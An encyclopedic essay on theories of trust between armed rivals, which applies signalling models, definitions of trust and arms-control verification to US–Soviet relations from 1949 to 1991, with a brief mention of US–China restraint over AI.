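# Theories of trust between adversaries and the US–Soviet case

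## What is the trust problem between two armed rivals?

Political scientists use theories of trust between adversaries to explain how two armed states that fear each other come to cooperate, or why they fail to. Trust here means expecting the other side not to exploit one's vulnerability, and it does not require liking or shared values. The standard case is the Cold War, the rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union that followed the Second World War and ended with the Soviet collapse in 1991. The two governments armed against each other for four decades, reached some agreements and missed other chances, and then ended the rivalry without fighting each other. The question matters again because the United States and China must each decide how far to restrain powerful AI without knowing whether the other will do the same. The 2026 summits between their leaders also revive the old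 question of what a government can learn from meeting its rival that it cannot learn from the rival's conduct.

The United States faced a fairly pure form of the problem in the autumn of 1949. The Soviet Union had tested its first atomic bomb that August, and American officials had to decide whether to develop the far more powerful hydrogen bomb. In a memorandum published in *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, the members of the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian body in charge of American nuclear weapons work, described a bomb that would obliterate 100 square miles or more and wrote that they could not settle the question among themselves. Their scientific advisers, the General Advisory Committee (1949), met on 29 and 30 October and opposed building it. Most of the advisers wanted the United States to promise unconditionally not to develop the weapon, while the others would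 have made the promise depend on how the Soviet Union responded.

President Truman overruled the committee in January 1950. The physicist Herbert York later judged, in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, that the advisers had been basically right. The argument at the time was about what would happen if America held back and Russia did not. Jervis (1978) recounts in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* that opponents of a crash programme thought the American margin of safety was wide enough to survive a Soviet lead. Advocates of the programme answered, "If we let the Russians get the super first, catastrophe becomes all but certain."

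By then, Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who spied for the Soviet Union, had passed on material so elaborate that Soviet leaders took it as proof of an intensive American effort, according to *Scientific American*'s *The Riddle of the Third Idea*. They ordered a second theoretical team to join the work. One of its members, Andrei Sakharov, invented a new design for the bomb within months. Each government was guessing at what the other was building, and had much less evidence about why the other was building it.

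### The security dilemma

Political scientists call this problem the security dilemma, in which steps that one state takes for its own safety make another less safe. John Herz coined the term around 1950, and the historian Herbert Butterfield described much the same problem at about the same time. Jervis shows what is distinctive about it by comparing states with householders. A family can bar its windows without alarming the neighbors. But a British navy large enough to protect Britain's shipping could also raid the coast or cut off the trade of any other maritime country, whatever the British intended.

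Booth and Wheeler (2008), in *Rethinking the Security Dilemma*, trace the uncertainty to the weapons themselves and to the people who control them. Few weapons are purely defensive. A missile shield looks protective to its owner, but a rival has to consider whether the owner might strike first and use the shield to stop the rival's surviving missiles. Leaders also cannot fully know what their counterparts are thinking, and those counterparts keep secrets and sometimes lie. Even good spies find it easier to count missiles than to learn what they are for. A correct judgment of a rival's intentions may not last either, because, as Jervis points out, leaders cannot bind their successors, so a state that is content today may become dissatisfied later.

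A government would most like to know its rival's type, meaning the motives that the rival knows and outsiders can only estimate. The literature mostly uses two types: security-seeking states, which prefer mutual cooperation to exploiting a rival, and greedy states, which would exploit a rival's cooperation whenever they could. Glaser (1997), in *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, chose the word "greedy" because the usual terms, "expansionist" and "aggressive", don't distinguish greed from fear. A frightened state may also expand, for instance to gain a buffer zone. Greedy states can also want security, so they too may be afraid.

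Two states may arm against each other even when both want only security. This is more troubling than a rivalry driven by greed, which is easy to understand. Jervis explains it with Rousseau's parable of the stag hunt. The hunters all like stag best, and they will catch one if they all stay at their posts. But if one runs off after a rabbit, the others get nothing. A hunter who suspects that another will run therefore has good reason to run first, and voicing the suspicion makes the others more likely to run.

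Officials do reason this way. Jervis quotes a 1903 British army memorandum about railways near the border of Persia and Afghanistan, which considered what would happen if Britain alone built a line, if Russia alone did, and if both did. Two railways would leave Britain poorer and no safer, but a Russian railway alone would be much worse, so the memorandum recommended building. It did not mention the possibility that neither country would build.

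The layout of the table below follows the basic model in Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2023), *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding*, with numbers added for illustration. Each entry is the value of an outcome to a security-seeking state that must choose before it knows what its rival has done.

| | Rival limits the weapon | Rival builds it |
|---|---|---|
| **State limits the weapon** | 1 | −2 |
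| **State builds it** | 0.5 | 0 |

For a security-seeking state, mutual restraint is the best result, and restraint that the rival exploits is the worst. Suppose the state is 90 per cent sure that its rival is also security-seeking, and expects such a rival to show restraint. Limiting the weapon is then worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2, or 0.7 on average, against 0.45 for building it, so the state limits it. If its confidence drops to 70 per cent, limiting is worth 0.1 and building 0.35, so the state builds. The break-even point is 80 per cent. A state can therefore think its rival is probably peaceful and still be right to arm, given its own estimates and preferences. A greedy state has no such threshold, because it does better by building whether or not its rival shows restraint.

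High confidence in the rival may not be enough either. Suppose the first state is 95 per cent sure of its rival but believes the rival is only 70 per cent sure of *it*. A security-seeking rival with so little confidence will build the weapon out of fear. The first state can work this out, so it expects to face the weapon whether the rival is greedy or frightened, and it builds too. Acemoglu and Wolitzky use "mistrust" for uncertainty about an adversary's preferences or capabilities, and "misunderstanding" for uncertainty about what the adversary has perceived or how far it trusts. Their modern example is Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan as Speaker of the House of Representatives, which most Americans regarded as consistent with the status quo but China viewed as a major escalation.

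The table also helps explain the quarrel of 1949. If a state loses 0.5 instead of 2 when its restraint is exploited, the confidence it needs before holding back falls from 80 per cent to 50. In Jervis's account, roughly this difference separated the two American camps. They could have held the same opinion of Stalin and still disagreed about the bomb, because one side thought the United States could withstand being wrong about him. Jervis concludes more generally that states find it easier to trust if they can survive being cheated or if no surprise attack can destroy them, since they can wait and see what the other side does.

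Scholars disagree about how often security-seeking states end up in this position. Offensive realists hold that governments must assume the worst about each other's intentions "because the worst is possible", as the political scientist Barry Posen puts it in a line quoted by Booth and Wheeler. Glaser rejects this reasoning because uncertainty alone is not evidence of hostility, and a state that always assumes the worst will choose needlessly provocative policies. According to Yoder and Haynes (2020), others go further and argue that rational, benign states should always be able to find a gesture that sacrifices enough to be believed but is not too risky to make. Whether and when the superpowers could have found such a gesture depends a good deal on what happened between them.

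### US–Soviet relations, 1945–1991

The wartime alliance against Germany broke down soon after victory in 1945. In 1948 Communists seized power in Czechoslovakia and the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin. The Soviet atomic test and the Communist victory in China followed in 1949. York recalls that people in the West generally saw these events as the creation of a single hostile bloc, and Truman made his decision in that mood. In June 1950 North Korea invaded the South with Soviet backing.

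Soviet foreign policy changed so fast in the spring of 1953, after Stalin died in March, that historians still ask whether a general settlement was possible. *The Cold War after Stalin's Death*, edited by Osgood and Larres, collects essays on this question. In 1955 the Soviet Union agreed to withdraw its troops from Austria. Nikita Khrushchev, who won the succession struggle, mixed peace offers with threats between October 1957, when the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite, and May 1960, when Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane. After the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, he dropped his pressure tactics and accepted a partial ban on nuclear tests, signed in August 1963. An account from the Hudson Institute dates the beginning of détente, the relaxation of tension, to this point.

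Détente reached its height in May 1972, when Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed agreements in Moscow limiting missile defences and long-range nuclear missiles. The Wilson Center's *Trust, but Verify* describes limited trust between the superpowers in the 1970s, though smaller states that relied on them for protection grew less certain of their own position. The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 ended what remained of détente. In 1983 Ronald Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire", and that November a NATO exercise, Able Archer, alarmed some Soviet officials.

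Mikhail Gorbachev took office in March 1985. He met Reagan at Geneva that November, at Reykjavik in October 1986, in Washington in December 1987, and in Moscow in the early summer of 1988. In Washington they signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which abolished a whole class of missiles. In December 1988 Gorbachev announced large unilateral cuts in Soviet forces. Communist governments fell across Eastern Europe during 1989, and that December he met George H. W. Bush at Malta. Bush and Gorbachev signed a treaty reducing long-range nuclear weapons in July 1991, five months before the Soviet Union dissolved.

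### Three accounts of trust

The rationalist account, which owes most to the political scientist Andrew Kydd, defines trust as one government's estimate of the chance that the other would return cooperation rather than exploit it. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, argues that trustworthy states can reassure each other with costly signals, actions that a greedy state would be less willing to take, provided that trustworthy states will run greater risks for the sake of cooperation. In his 2005 book, *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations*, he contends that most Cold War mistrust was justified because the Soviets were not trustworthy. Showing that a sequence of events fits such a model is weak evidence for it, since some version of the model will fit almost any sequence. The timing of changes in belief is a better test. It would count against Kydd if American trust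 in the Soviets did not change after gestures that a greedy state would have avoided, or if it rose when nothing informative had happened.

Deborah Larson traces the problem to the psychology of decision-makers. In *Trust and Missed Opportunities in International Relations* (1997), she defines a missed opportunity as a case in which the parties preferred, or would have preferred, at least one available alternative to no agreement. She argues that states with compatible preferences often miss such opportunities because policymakers misjudge the opponent's motives and then dismiss cooperative signals. In her book of the same year, *Anatomy of Mistrust*, she applies this argument to five periods from Stalin's death to Gorbachev and concludes that American leaders often refused Soviet offers to negotiate because they feared a trap.

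A critic could refute Larson on any one of these episodes by showing that no agreement acceptable to both sides was on offer, or that leaders rejected one for another reason, such as domestic politics. A critic could also grant that leaders acted from suspicion but argue that the suspicion was reasonable given what they knew. Larson and Kydd disagree about the facts on that last point, and Soviet records matter at least as much as American ones in settling it. They are closer on the remedy. Larson also thinks that a state can overcome distrust through unilateral concessions, if they form part of a consistent policy, or through small agreements that let each side test the other's good faith without risking much.

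Nicholas Wheeler's *Trusting Enemies* (2018) locates trust in the relationship between two people, above all two leaders who meet face to face, rather than in the state or the individual. At its strongest this becomes bonded trust, in which the leaders stop calculating the risk that the other will betray them. In a published exchange about the book (Jervis, Stein and colleagues 2019, *Roundtable XI-4*), Wheeler says one should expect to observe words that show a bond forming and no calculation of risk between the two leaders. Evidence that supposedly bonded leaders were still weighing each other's reliability would count against his theory, but he says continued military planning by their governments would not, which makes the theory hard to test without private papers. Applying this standard to his own material, he finds that Bush left Malta with a good opinion of Gorbachev but went on calculating,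 notably about whether Gorbachev would use force in the Baltic republics.

Janice Gross Stein, one of the reviewers in the exchange, offers a different kind of counterexample, in which leaders read an enemy correctly without any bond. Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, went to Jerusalem in 1977. Although he and the Israeli prime minister, Menachem Begin, disliked each other intensely, most of Israel's senior leaders correctly judged that Sadat wanted peace, and a lasting treaty followed after two years of hard bargaining. Wheeler replies that Begin himself did not take the visit as evidence of peaceful intent, and that the treaty needed American mediation.

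## When does cooperation with a rival amount to trust?

Sadat and Begin made a lasting peace while disliking each other, and whether they also trusted each other depends on what the word means. A later Israeli prime minister, Ehud Barak, saw no need to settle that. To the question whether he trusted the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat, Barak replied that he didn't know what it meant to trust, and that the real question was whether some agreement would leave both sides better off. The remark appears in a student essay, E-International Relations' *Does Cooperation at the International Level Require Trust?*

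Rivals can cooperate without trust. Each superpower's ability to retaliate was enough to deter the other from a nuclear attack for four decades. Each government relied on the other's restraint, but reliance is weaker than trust. The philosopher Annette Baier illustrated the difference with Immanuel Kant's neighbours, who set their clocks by his daily walk. If Kant had slept in, he would have inconvenienced them but not betrayed them. For Baier, trust means accepting that others could harm us while judging that they will not. *Trust or verification?* (2016), by Wheeler, Baker and Considine, builds on this idea.

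Trust is the prediction that a rival could do harm but will choose not to. An analyst may predict that a rival will keep a treaty because it has no means of breaking it, but that prediction is not trust.

Confidence is harder to separate from trust, partly because the word has two uses. The sociologist Niklas Luhmann used "confidence" for expectations that people hold without considering alternatives, and "trust" for cases where people see a risk and go ahead anyway. Arms controllers use "confidence" to mean something closer to evidence. Fisher (1998) describes the confidence-building measures that the two Cold War alliances adopted in Europe, such as advance notice of military exercises, as "credible evidence of the absence of feared threats". Egeland (2025) discusses trust and confidence together in an article on how states create and sustain international regimes. In Luhmann's terms, trust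 would probably matter most at the start of a regime, because governments have to weigh the risk when they join. After years of uneventful inspections, they may stop thinking about it.

### Four definitions

Kydd defined trust in his 2005 book. The political scientist Aaron Hoffman defined it in a 2002 article on trust between states and kept the core of his definition in a later book. The political theorist Russell Hardin called his version "encapsulated interest". Vincent Keating and Jan Ruzicka hold that trust begins when the sense of risk ends. All these definitions concern trust in a particular partner, whereas generalised trust is a personal disposition to expect honest cooperation from most others.

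| | What trust is | What would show it in the record |
|---|---|---|
| **Kydd** | A belief that the rival prefers mutual cooperation to exploiting one's own cooperation | Private estimates of the rival's motives, improving after gestures that a greedy state would avoid |
| **Hoffman** | A willingness to put one's interests under another's control, in the belief that the other will protect them even at some cost to itself | Policies that give the rival discretion or relax oversight of it, with papers showing that officials expected fair treatment |
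| **Hardin** | An expectation that the other will take one's interests seriously because it values continuing the relationship | Officials citing the rival's stake in future dealings, and growing more doubtful as that future shortens |
| **Keating and Ruzicka** | A relationship in which one feels little or no vulnerability | No reserve forces, fallback plans or other protection against betrayal by the partner |

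Kydd and Hardin both treat trust as a judgment about what the other side wants, but they differ on whether a rival that cooperates only to preserve the relationship can be trusted. Suppose the Soviet Union would have liked to break a treaty and kept it only because it wanted the next one. An American who understood this could trust the Soviet Union in Hardin's sense but not in Kydd's. For Kydd, cooperation that depends on fear of punishment does not involve trust. In practice, a government that trusts in Hardin's sense must keep reassessing how much its rival values the relationship. Andornino and Caffarena (2024) nonetheless take Hardin's idea as their starting point for trust between states.

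Some philosophers deny that either of these is trust. Laurence Becker argued that calculated trust is no different from knowledge and power. Farrell, in *Trust, Distrust, and Power*, thinks Becker oversimplifies. Becker's objection fits a state that knows its rival cannot cheat, but it fits poorly when a state is only 85 per cent sure and takes the risk, because that state has neither certainty nor control.

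Wheeler (2008) uses a different objection against Kydd, taken from Martin Hollis. Hollis argued that purely self-interested actors will exploit others whenever they benefit from it, so trust requires people who will sometimes pass up the gain. Kydd can answer that a security-seeking state does best under mutual restraint, so it loses nothing by cooperating. Hollis's argument does apply to a greedy state, but Kydd would not advise trusting one. Part of the objection still stands, because trust in Kydd's sense concerns a rival's preferences, not its sense of obligation, and therefore lasts only as long as those preferences do.

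Hoffman sets a stricter standard for trust than Kydd. A warm opinion of the rival in a private memorandum isn't enough, because the trusting government must also give the rival control over something. In *Building Trust*, Hoffman also argues that trust comes after agreement, not before it as people usually imagine. It follows agreements that protect governments from two things they fear, domination by outsiders and competition from opponents at home. Such agreements guarantee each government a say in joint decisions and include concessions that placate its domestic critics. The superpowers had few agreements of this kind, which makes the Cold War a hard case for his theory.

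### The hedging test

Hedging means keeping protection in place in case a partner cheats. Keating and Ruzicka argued in 2014 that the absence of hedging is a sign of a trusting relationship, because people who trust don't knowingly feel vulnerable and so see nothing to guard against. This test is practical for historians because they can often find out whether a government kept spare missiles or wrote plans for a betrayal, but can seldom know what a leader was thinking.

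The idea of trust as a habit works best for old friendships. Wheeler and colleagues accept that partners such as Britain and the United States may not always be aware of their exposure. In *From trust to trusting*, Wille (2025) describes such habits in terms that allow trust to be the background to officials' routines, a product of them, or a practice in its own right.

The test is nearly useless for enemies. Both superpowers kept thousands of nuclear warheads ready for use against each other until the end of their rivalry, so the test gives the same result for 1983 as for 1990 and does not detect the change that scholars want to explain. Wheeler and colleagues object that it leaves out people who know they are exposed but aren't troubled by it because they trust. They also distinguish doubts about a partner's authenticity, meaning whether the partner has hostile intentions, from doubts about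 the partner's capacity to keep promises. A leader who prepares for a partner's defeat at the next election may still trust that partner completely.

The test can also indicate trust where none exists. A state may leave itself unprotected because it lacks the means to protect itself, or because cheating would barely hurt it. Andornino and Caffarena argue that the spread of hedging increases uncertainty and has helped to make mistrust pervasive in today's international relations. If they are right, a government that hedges out of mild caution may create the mistrust that an observer later infers from its hedges.

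### Three treaties

In the Interim Agreement of May 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union froze their numbers of launchers for long-range missiles. Neither side could send inspectors. They relied on "national technical means", chiefly photographic satellites, and promised not to interfere with each other's satellites or hide launchers from them. Wheeler and colleagues describe a standard by which verification must reveal a militarily significant violation early enough for the other side to respond. Satellites could meet that standard for missile silos, which are large and slow to build. Deep Cuts' *Future Formats of Nuclear Arms Control* cites the agreement as an early example with little or no verification, which is fair regarding inspections but understates what the satellites could do.

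An American official could therefore support the freeze while believing that the Soviets would cheat if they could get away with it. The agreement involved little trust by Hoffman's definition, since neither government gave the other much control over its interests. It is also poor evidence of trust in Kydd's sense, because a greedy state might have signed just as readily. The agreement more easily meets Hardin's definition, provided that officials on each side relied on the other's wish to keep the arrangement going.

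Governments had signed the Biological Weapons Convention a month earlier. It provided for no inspections, and satellites could not replace them, because a weapons laboratory looks much like a vaccine plant from above. The United States signed anyway. Nixon had renounced American biological weapons in November 1969 without asking for anything in return, and his officials expected nuclear weapons to deter a biological attack.

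We can infer trust from cooperation only if we know how much the state would have lost had the other side cheated. Suppose that loss falls from 2 to 0.05 in the hydrogen bomb example. To hold back, a state then needs to be only about 9 per cent confident that the other side will do the same, rather than 80 per cent. It could sensibly sign while 90 per cent sure that the other side would cheat.

The Soviet Union did cheat, on a very large scale, and the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged its biological weapons programme in 1992. This is an awkward case for Keating and Ruzicka's test. The United States kept no biological arsenal in reserve, which looks like trust by that test, although indifference is a more accurate description. A defender of the test could count American nuclear weapons as the hedge, but then no treaty the superpowers signed could qualify as trust.

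The INF Treaty of December 1987 is harder to classify, because it combined strict inspections with signs of a real change of mind. It banned land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By June 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. Inspectors checked the declared stocks at the start, watched the destruction and confirmed that bases had closed. For 13 years each side could also visit declared sites at short notice, up to 20 times a year for the first three years, 15 for the next five and 10 for the last five. American inspectors were also stationed at the gates of a missile plant in Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors at one in Magna, Utah, to check what came out.

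Even these rules left gaps. American negotiators had wanted the right to inspect any site at short notice, but Washington dropped the demand in 1987, partly because Soviet inspectors would have gained the same access to American plants. Each side could keep the nuclear warheads from the missiles it destroyed. In 1990 East Germany disclosed that it held SS-23 missiles, a banned type, which the Soviet Union had supplied without telling the American negotiators.

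### "Trust, but verify"

At the signing Reagan quoted a Russian proverb, "trust, but verify", which treats trust and verification as separate but complementary. Many officials have thought instead that verification replaces trust. On this view, a state that trusted its rival would not need inspectors, so heavy inspection is a sign of low trust. American governments mostly reasoned this way during the Cold War, and the Obama administration did so again in defending the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. Secretary of State John Kerry insisted that not one sentence of the deal depended on promises or trust. *Trust but Quantify* (Miars, Riley and colleagues, 2026) starts from a similar premise, that an arms control agreement is only as strong as the ability to verify compliance.

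Some officials in the first Reagan administration believed that a Marxist-Leninist state must be cheating, so they took even a record of compliance as camouflage. The verification specialist Allan Krass pointed out in 1985 that if officials assumed this, inspection could never build trust and would only lead to demands for more inspection. Soviet officials argued the reverse. Roland Timerbaev of the Soviet foreign ministry wrote in 1983 that arms agreements must rest on a degree of mutual trust. This position suited the Soviet government, which did not want inspectors.

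Wheeler and colleagues side with Timerbaev on the principle, arguing that accepting inspectors is itself an act of trust and that Gorbachev would not have accepted them without a better opinion of Reagan. In 1986 Gorbachev agreed to on-site inspections at the Stockholm talks on military activities in Europe, although the General Staff, the defence ministry and the KGB opposed them. Marshal Akhromeyev, the chief of the General Staff, repeatedly accused the Soviet negotiator of treason.

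Gorbachev made three more concessions in 1987. In February he offered to separate the missile treaty from the dispute over Reagan's planned missile shield. In June he accepted inspections at missile factories and storage sites, and in July he proposed also removing shorter-range missiles from Europe and Asia. The United States made no equivalent concessions, but it refrained from exploiting his. Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, recalled a deliberate policy of not gloating about them in public.

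Inspections could not protect Gorbachev from the political risk. Reagan had less than two years left in office, his party had lost the Senate, and the Iran-Contra scandal was dominating his presidency. He might well have been unable to deliver the agreement on long-range weapons that Gorbachev wanted next, which would have left Gorbachev exposed to hardliners at home.

Later treaties give this argument some support. START I, the 1991 treaty on long-range weapons, scores 58.69 for intensity of verification, against 53.74 for the INF Treaty, according to the Alva Myrdal Centre (AMC) at Uppsala University (AMC, 2026). If verification simply replaced trust, the superpowers should have wanted less of it as relations improved. The gap is small, though, and AMC's explanation, that both governments had the same incentive and ability to demand rigorous checks, doesn't require trust.

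The argument is weakest on Gorbachev's own state of mind. The generals' anger shows that they felt exposed, but Gorbachev may not have. His adviser Anatoly Chernyaev said that Gorbachev believed no one would attack the Soviet Union, so with a nuclear arsenal behind him he may have felt that he risked little by admitting inspectors. Wheeler and colleagues answer that vulnerability has no objective measure and that leaders judge for themselves how much they can accept. That makes Gorbachev's own judgment decisive, and the evidence about it is mixed. In his memoirs he called an April 1987 meeting with George Shultz, Reagan's Secretary of State, a milestone, but at the time he complained to the Politburo that Shultz had brought nothing new. He had also accepted the Stockholm inspections before the Reykjavik summit, while he was still disappointed by Reagan's response to his disarmament plan.

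Reagan's proverb, "trust, but verify", probably holds in a modest form. Wheeler and colleagues concede that neither Reagan nor Gorbachev could have won over the sceptics in his own government without strict inspections. The inspections reassured people who did not trust the other side, and some trust between the two leaders may have helped to get inspectors admitted.

### What each account means by trust

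The rationalist account uses Kydd's definition of trust, and Larson's missed-opportunity account also treats trust as a judgment of the opponent's motives. Their disagreement over American suspicion is therefore about the Cold War rather than the definition of trust.

Wheeler's interpersonal account defines trust in two ways. Trust that is still forming means accepting vulnerability, a definition close to Hoffman's. Bonded trust means no longer weighing the risks, a standard so strict that few relationships meet it. Jervis and colleagues note that only one of the three cases in *Trusting Enemies* ends in bonded trust. Wheeler's disagreement with Kydd is therefore partly about definitions. If Gorbachev raised his estimate of Reagan after Reykjavik but went on weighing the risks, Kydd would say that his trust had grown and Wheeler would say that it had not yet become a bond, and both could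 be right. They also disagree about causes. Wheeler thinks that meeting Reagan in person changed what Gorbachev was willing to risk, while in Kydd's theory a meeting can build trust only by giving one leader information about the other's motives.

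## How could a calculating state come to trust its rival?

A government that treats trust as an estimate of its rival's motives needs evidence to raise that estimate. Promises are poor evidence, because a greedy state would make the same ones. Good behaviour isn't conclusive either, since a greedy state may behave well for years while it waits for a better opportunity. Kydd published a model of reassurance in 2000, and returned to it in his 2005 book, to show what kind of behaviour a wary government should believe.

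### Two rounds and two types

The model has two states and two rounds. Each state knows its own type, security-seeking or greedy, but can only estimate the probability that the other is security-seeking. In the first round, both decide at the same time whether to cooperate or defect over something of limited value, such as a modest cut in arms. Each sees what the other did and revises its estimate. In the second round they choose again, usually over something that matters more.

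The two states choose at the same moment. This matters because a state that moved second could see its rival's choice before deciding, and would have no trust problem. Real rivals rarely get to see the other's choice first, because either can cheat for some time before the other notices and responds.

The second round is easier to analyse because nothing follows it. Suppose each state gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect, while a state that cooperates when its rival defects gets −0.9. The two types differ only in what they get from defecting when the rival cooperates. A greedy state gets 1.5, more than it gets from mutual cooperation, but a security-seeking state gets −0.1 because it has spoiled an arrangement it wanted. A state whose cooperation is exploited loses less here than in the hydrogen bomb example, where it lost 2.

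Let *p* be the chance that the rival is security-seeking, and assume that such a rival would cooperate. For a security-seeking state, cooperating is worth *p* × 1 − (1 − *p*) × 0.9, or 1.9*p* − 0.9, and defecting is worth −0.1*p*. The two are equal when 2.0*p* = 0.9, so the state should cooperate only if *p* is at least 0.45.

Now suppose that each state starts with a 0.30 estimate that its rival is security-seeking. If they had only one round, both would defect, even if both were security-seeking. With more rounds, each can learn about its rival from the first, provided the two types behave differently in it. Suppose every security-seeking state takes the first cooperative step, and 20 per cent of greedy states also take it in order to deceive. Out of 100 possible rivals, all 30 security-seeking ones and 14 of the 70 greedy ones take the step. A rival that has taken it is therefore security-seeking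 in 30 cases out of 44, and the estimate rises from 0.30 to about 0.68.

This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. The new estimate is well above 0.45, so cooperating in the second round now makes sense. The evidence is far from conclusive, since almost a third of the rivals that pass the test are greedy. With these numbers, cooperation would still make sense even if up to about 52 per cent of greedy states copied the step.

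A refusal is also evidence. If every security-seeking state takes the step, a state that refuses must be greedy. But actual governments may refuse because they are frightened or because the army objects, which makes cooperation less common and refusals harder to interpret. Suppose only 60 per cent of security-seeking states take the step. The estimated probability that the rival is security-seeking then rises to 0.56 after a cooperative move, instead of 0.68, and falls to about 0.18 after a refusal, instead of to zero.

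### How large the first step should be

The 20 per cent in this example was an assumption. In the model, the share of greedy states that take the step depends on how much is at stake in the first round compared with the second.

A greedy state that cooperates in the first round gives up the chance to cheat immediately, but it may win the rival's confidence and cheat later, when there is more to gain. If the first step is trivial, cooperating sacrifices so little that every greedy state will do it, and the observer's estimate stays at 0.30. If the first step is very large, a greedy state would rather cheat at once, so cooperation would be excellent evidence of good motives. But a security-seeking state won't take such a large step either, because it has too much to lose if the rival cheats.

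Let *s* be the value of the first choice as a multiple of the second, and take a security-seeking state that sees a 30 per cent chance that its rival is like-minded. Under the payoffs above, taking the first step gives it a 30 per cent chance of earning 1 in the second round, or 0.30 on average, but leaves it worse off in the first round than defecting by an average of 0.30 × *s*. It will therefore take any first step that matters no more than the second choice does. A greedy state with the same estimate expects 0.30 × 1.5, or 0.45, from cheating a trusting partner later. Pretending to be security-seeking lowers its average first-round payoff by 0.78 × *s*, so it will pretend only when *s* is below about 0.58. Any first step worth between 58 and 100 per cent of the second choice will separate the two types.

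Outside that range, the model in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) predicts worse outcomes. When trust starts high and the first-round stakes are low, all states cooperate at first, and greedy states cheat in the second round. When trust starts low and the first-round stakes are high, all states defect throughout. When both are low, greedy states sometimes bluff by cooperating first, so security-seeking states only sometimes respond to cooperation with cooperation.

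Kydd (2000), in *Overcoming Mistrust*, finds that small initial gestures can also build trust in groups larger than two, where each member gains by letting the others cooperate.

A government's own policy affects how much it can learn about a rival's motives. Diplomats often recommend strict reciprocity, answering each cooperative act with another and each hostile act in kind. *Trust Cooperation and the Tradeoffs of Reciprocity* points out that this gives even hostile states a strong reason to cooperate. The government gets more cooperation in the short run, but learns less about the rival's motives from each cooperative act. A government that wants to learn those motives may have to reward cooperation less reliably, and so give up some useful cooperation with states it would never trust.

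### When trust starts very low

Kydd concludes in his 2005 book that security-seeking states can find signals that will reassure each other, "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with". If they are more suspicious, they need to start with smaller signals.

In *The Domestic Sources of International Trust* (*American Political Science Review*, 2026), Goldfien, Joseph and McManus reach a gloomier result for arms cuts and similar steps. They find that below a minimum level of initial trust, both states defect in both rounds and neither learns anything. Each holds back because it fears its rival, which may be greedy or merely frightened.

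Part of the disagreement comes from how the models are set up. In the basic version of the article's model, the first choice matters as much as the second. In the calculation above, a security-seeking state with an estimate of 0.30 is barely willing to take a first step that large, and at 0.29 it would refuse. Kydd lets the states choose a smaller first step, but that doesn't always solve the problem, as the table below shows. It gives the range of first steps, as multiples of the second choice, that a security-seeking state would take and a greedy one would refuse. The middle column uses the payoffs from this section, which Goldfien and his co-authors also use for their illustrations. The right-hand column uses those in Yoder and Haynes's version of Kydd's model.

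| Initial trust | Greedy state gains 1.5 times the value of mutual cooperation by cheating | Greedy state gains no more than that value by cheating |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.81 to 4.0 | 0.80 to 4.0 |
| 0.30 | 0.58 to 1.0 | 0.60 to 1.5 |
| 0.20 | 0.37 to 0.40 | 0.40 to 0.67 |
| 0.10 | none | 0.20 to 0.25 |
| 0.05 | none | 0.10 to 0.11 |

In the right-hand column, some suitable step exists at every level of trust, as Kydd says. In the middle column, the range of suitable steps shrinks to nothing at a trust level of about 0.17, because a very greedy state has so much to gain from later cheating that it will copy any step a peaceful state would dare to take. Kydd's condition that trustworthy states will run greater risks for cooperation rules this case out. His claim that a signal always exists depends on that condition, and a suspicious government has no particular reason to assume it holds.

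The right-hand column also shows a difficulty. With initial trust of 0.05, the first step must be worth between 10 and 11 per cent of the second choice. No foreign ministry can measure the value of a concession that finely, and the rival would have to put the same value on it. Critics call this the Goldilocks problem. A small gesture may also pass unnoticed, since dismantling a few missiles may look like routine maintenance.

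Goldfien, Joseph and McManus propose that a state begin with a step whose payoff depends little on what its rival does. Whether a state gains or loses by cutting its arms depends largely on whether the rival cuts too. If it frees political prisoners or reforms its economy, most of the effects, good or bad, are domestic. According to Penn State's *McManus Publishes Article in APSR*, such policies can help reveal a state's intentions abroad without exposing it to exploitation.

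The article measures this independence on a scale from 0, where the payoff depends on the rival's choice in the usual way, to 1, where the rival's choice makes no difference. If both states' first choices score above *k*/(1 + *k* − *L*), security-seeking states can build trust even if each begins almost certain that the other is greedy. Here *k* is the loss from cooperating with a state that cheats, and *L* is what a security-seeking state gets from cheating. With the numbers in this section, the threshold is 0.9/(1 + 0.9 + 0.1), or 0.45.

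That is the same figure as the trust threshold, and the arithmetic shows why. Suppose a security-seeking state is certain its rival will exploit it, and *b* is the independent share of its payoff. On that share it gets 1 for a reform it wants and −0.1 for going without. On the rest it gets −0.9 if it reforms and 0 if it doesn't. Reform is worth *b* − 0.9(1 − *b*) and doing nothing is worth −0.1*b*, so the two are equal when *b* is 0.45. The state therefore needs 45 per cent of its payoff to be safe from a bad partner, just as it needed a 45 per cent chance of a good one in the earlier calculation.

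Above the threshold, no first step is too big. A security-seeking state will carry out even a revolutionary reform, because it wants the reform for its own sake. A greedy state can no longer use the excuse that it would like to cooperate but is afraid of being the only one. On this account, trust could begin to grow under Gorbachev, even though both sides were too suspicious for serious arms control, because his first large changes were domestic.

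The reforms need not be liberal. The article's other case is South Korea, where Park Chung-hee took power in a coup in May 1961. Park had once had Communist connections, and American intelligence analysts could not rule out that he was a long-term Communist agent. The United States at first withheld recognition and support. Park's government suppressed Communists and began modernising the economy by authoritarian means. By October the American ambassador was reporting that the regime "offers much hope", and President Kennedy received Park at the White House before the end of the year. Park moved first, without any American concession in return. The model allows a state to move first like this if it is fairly confident of the other's motives and would have wanted the policy anyway.

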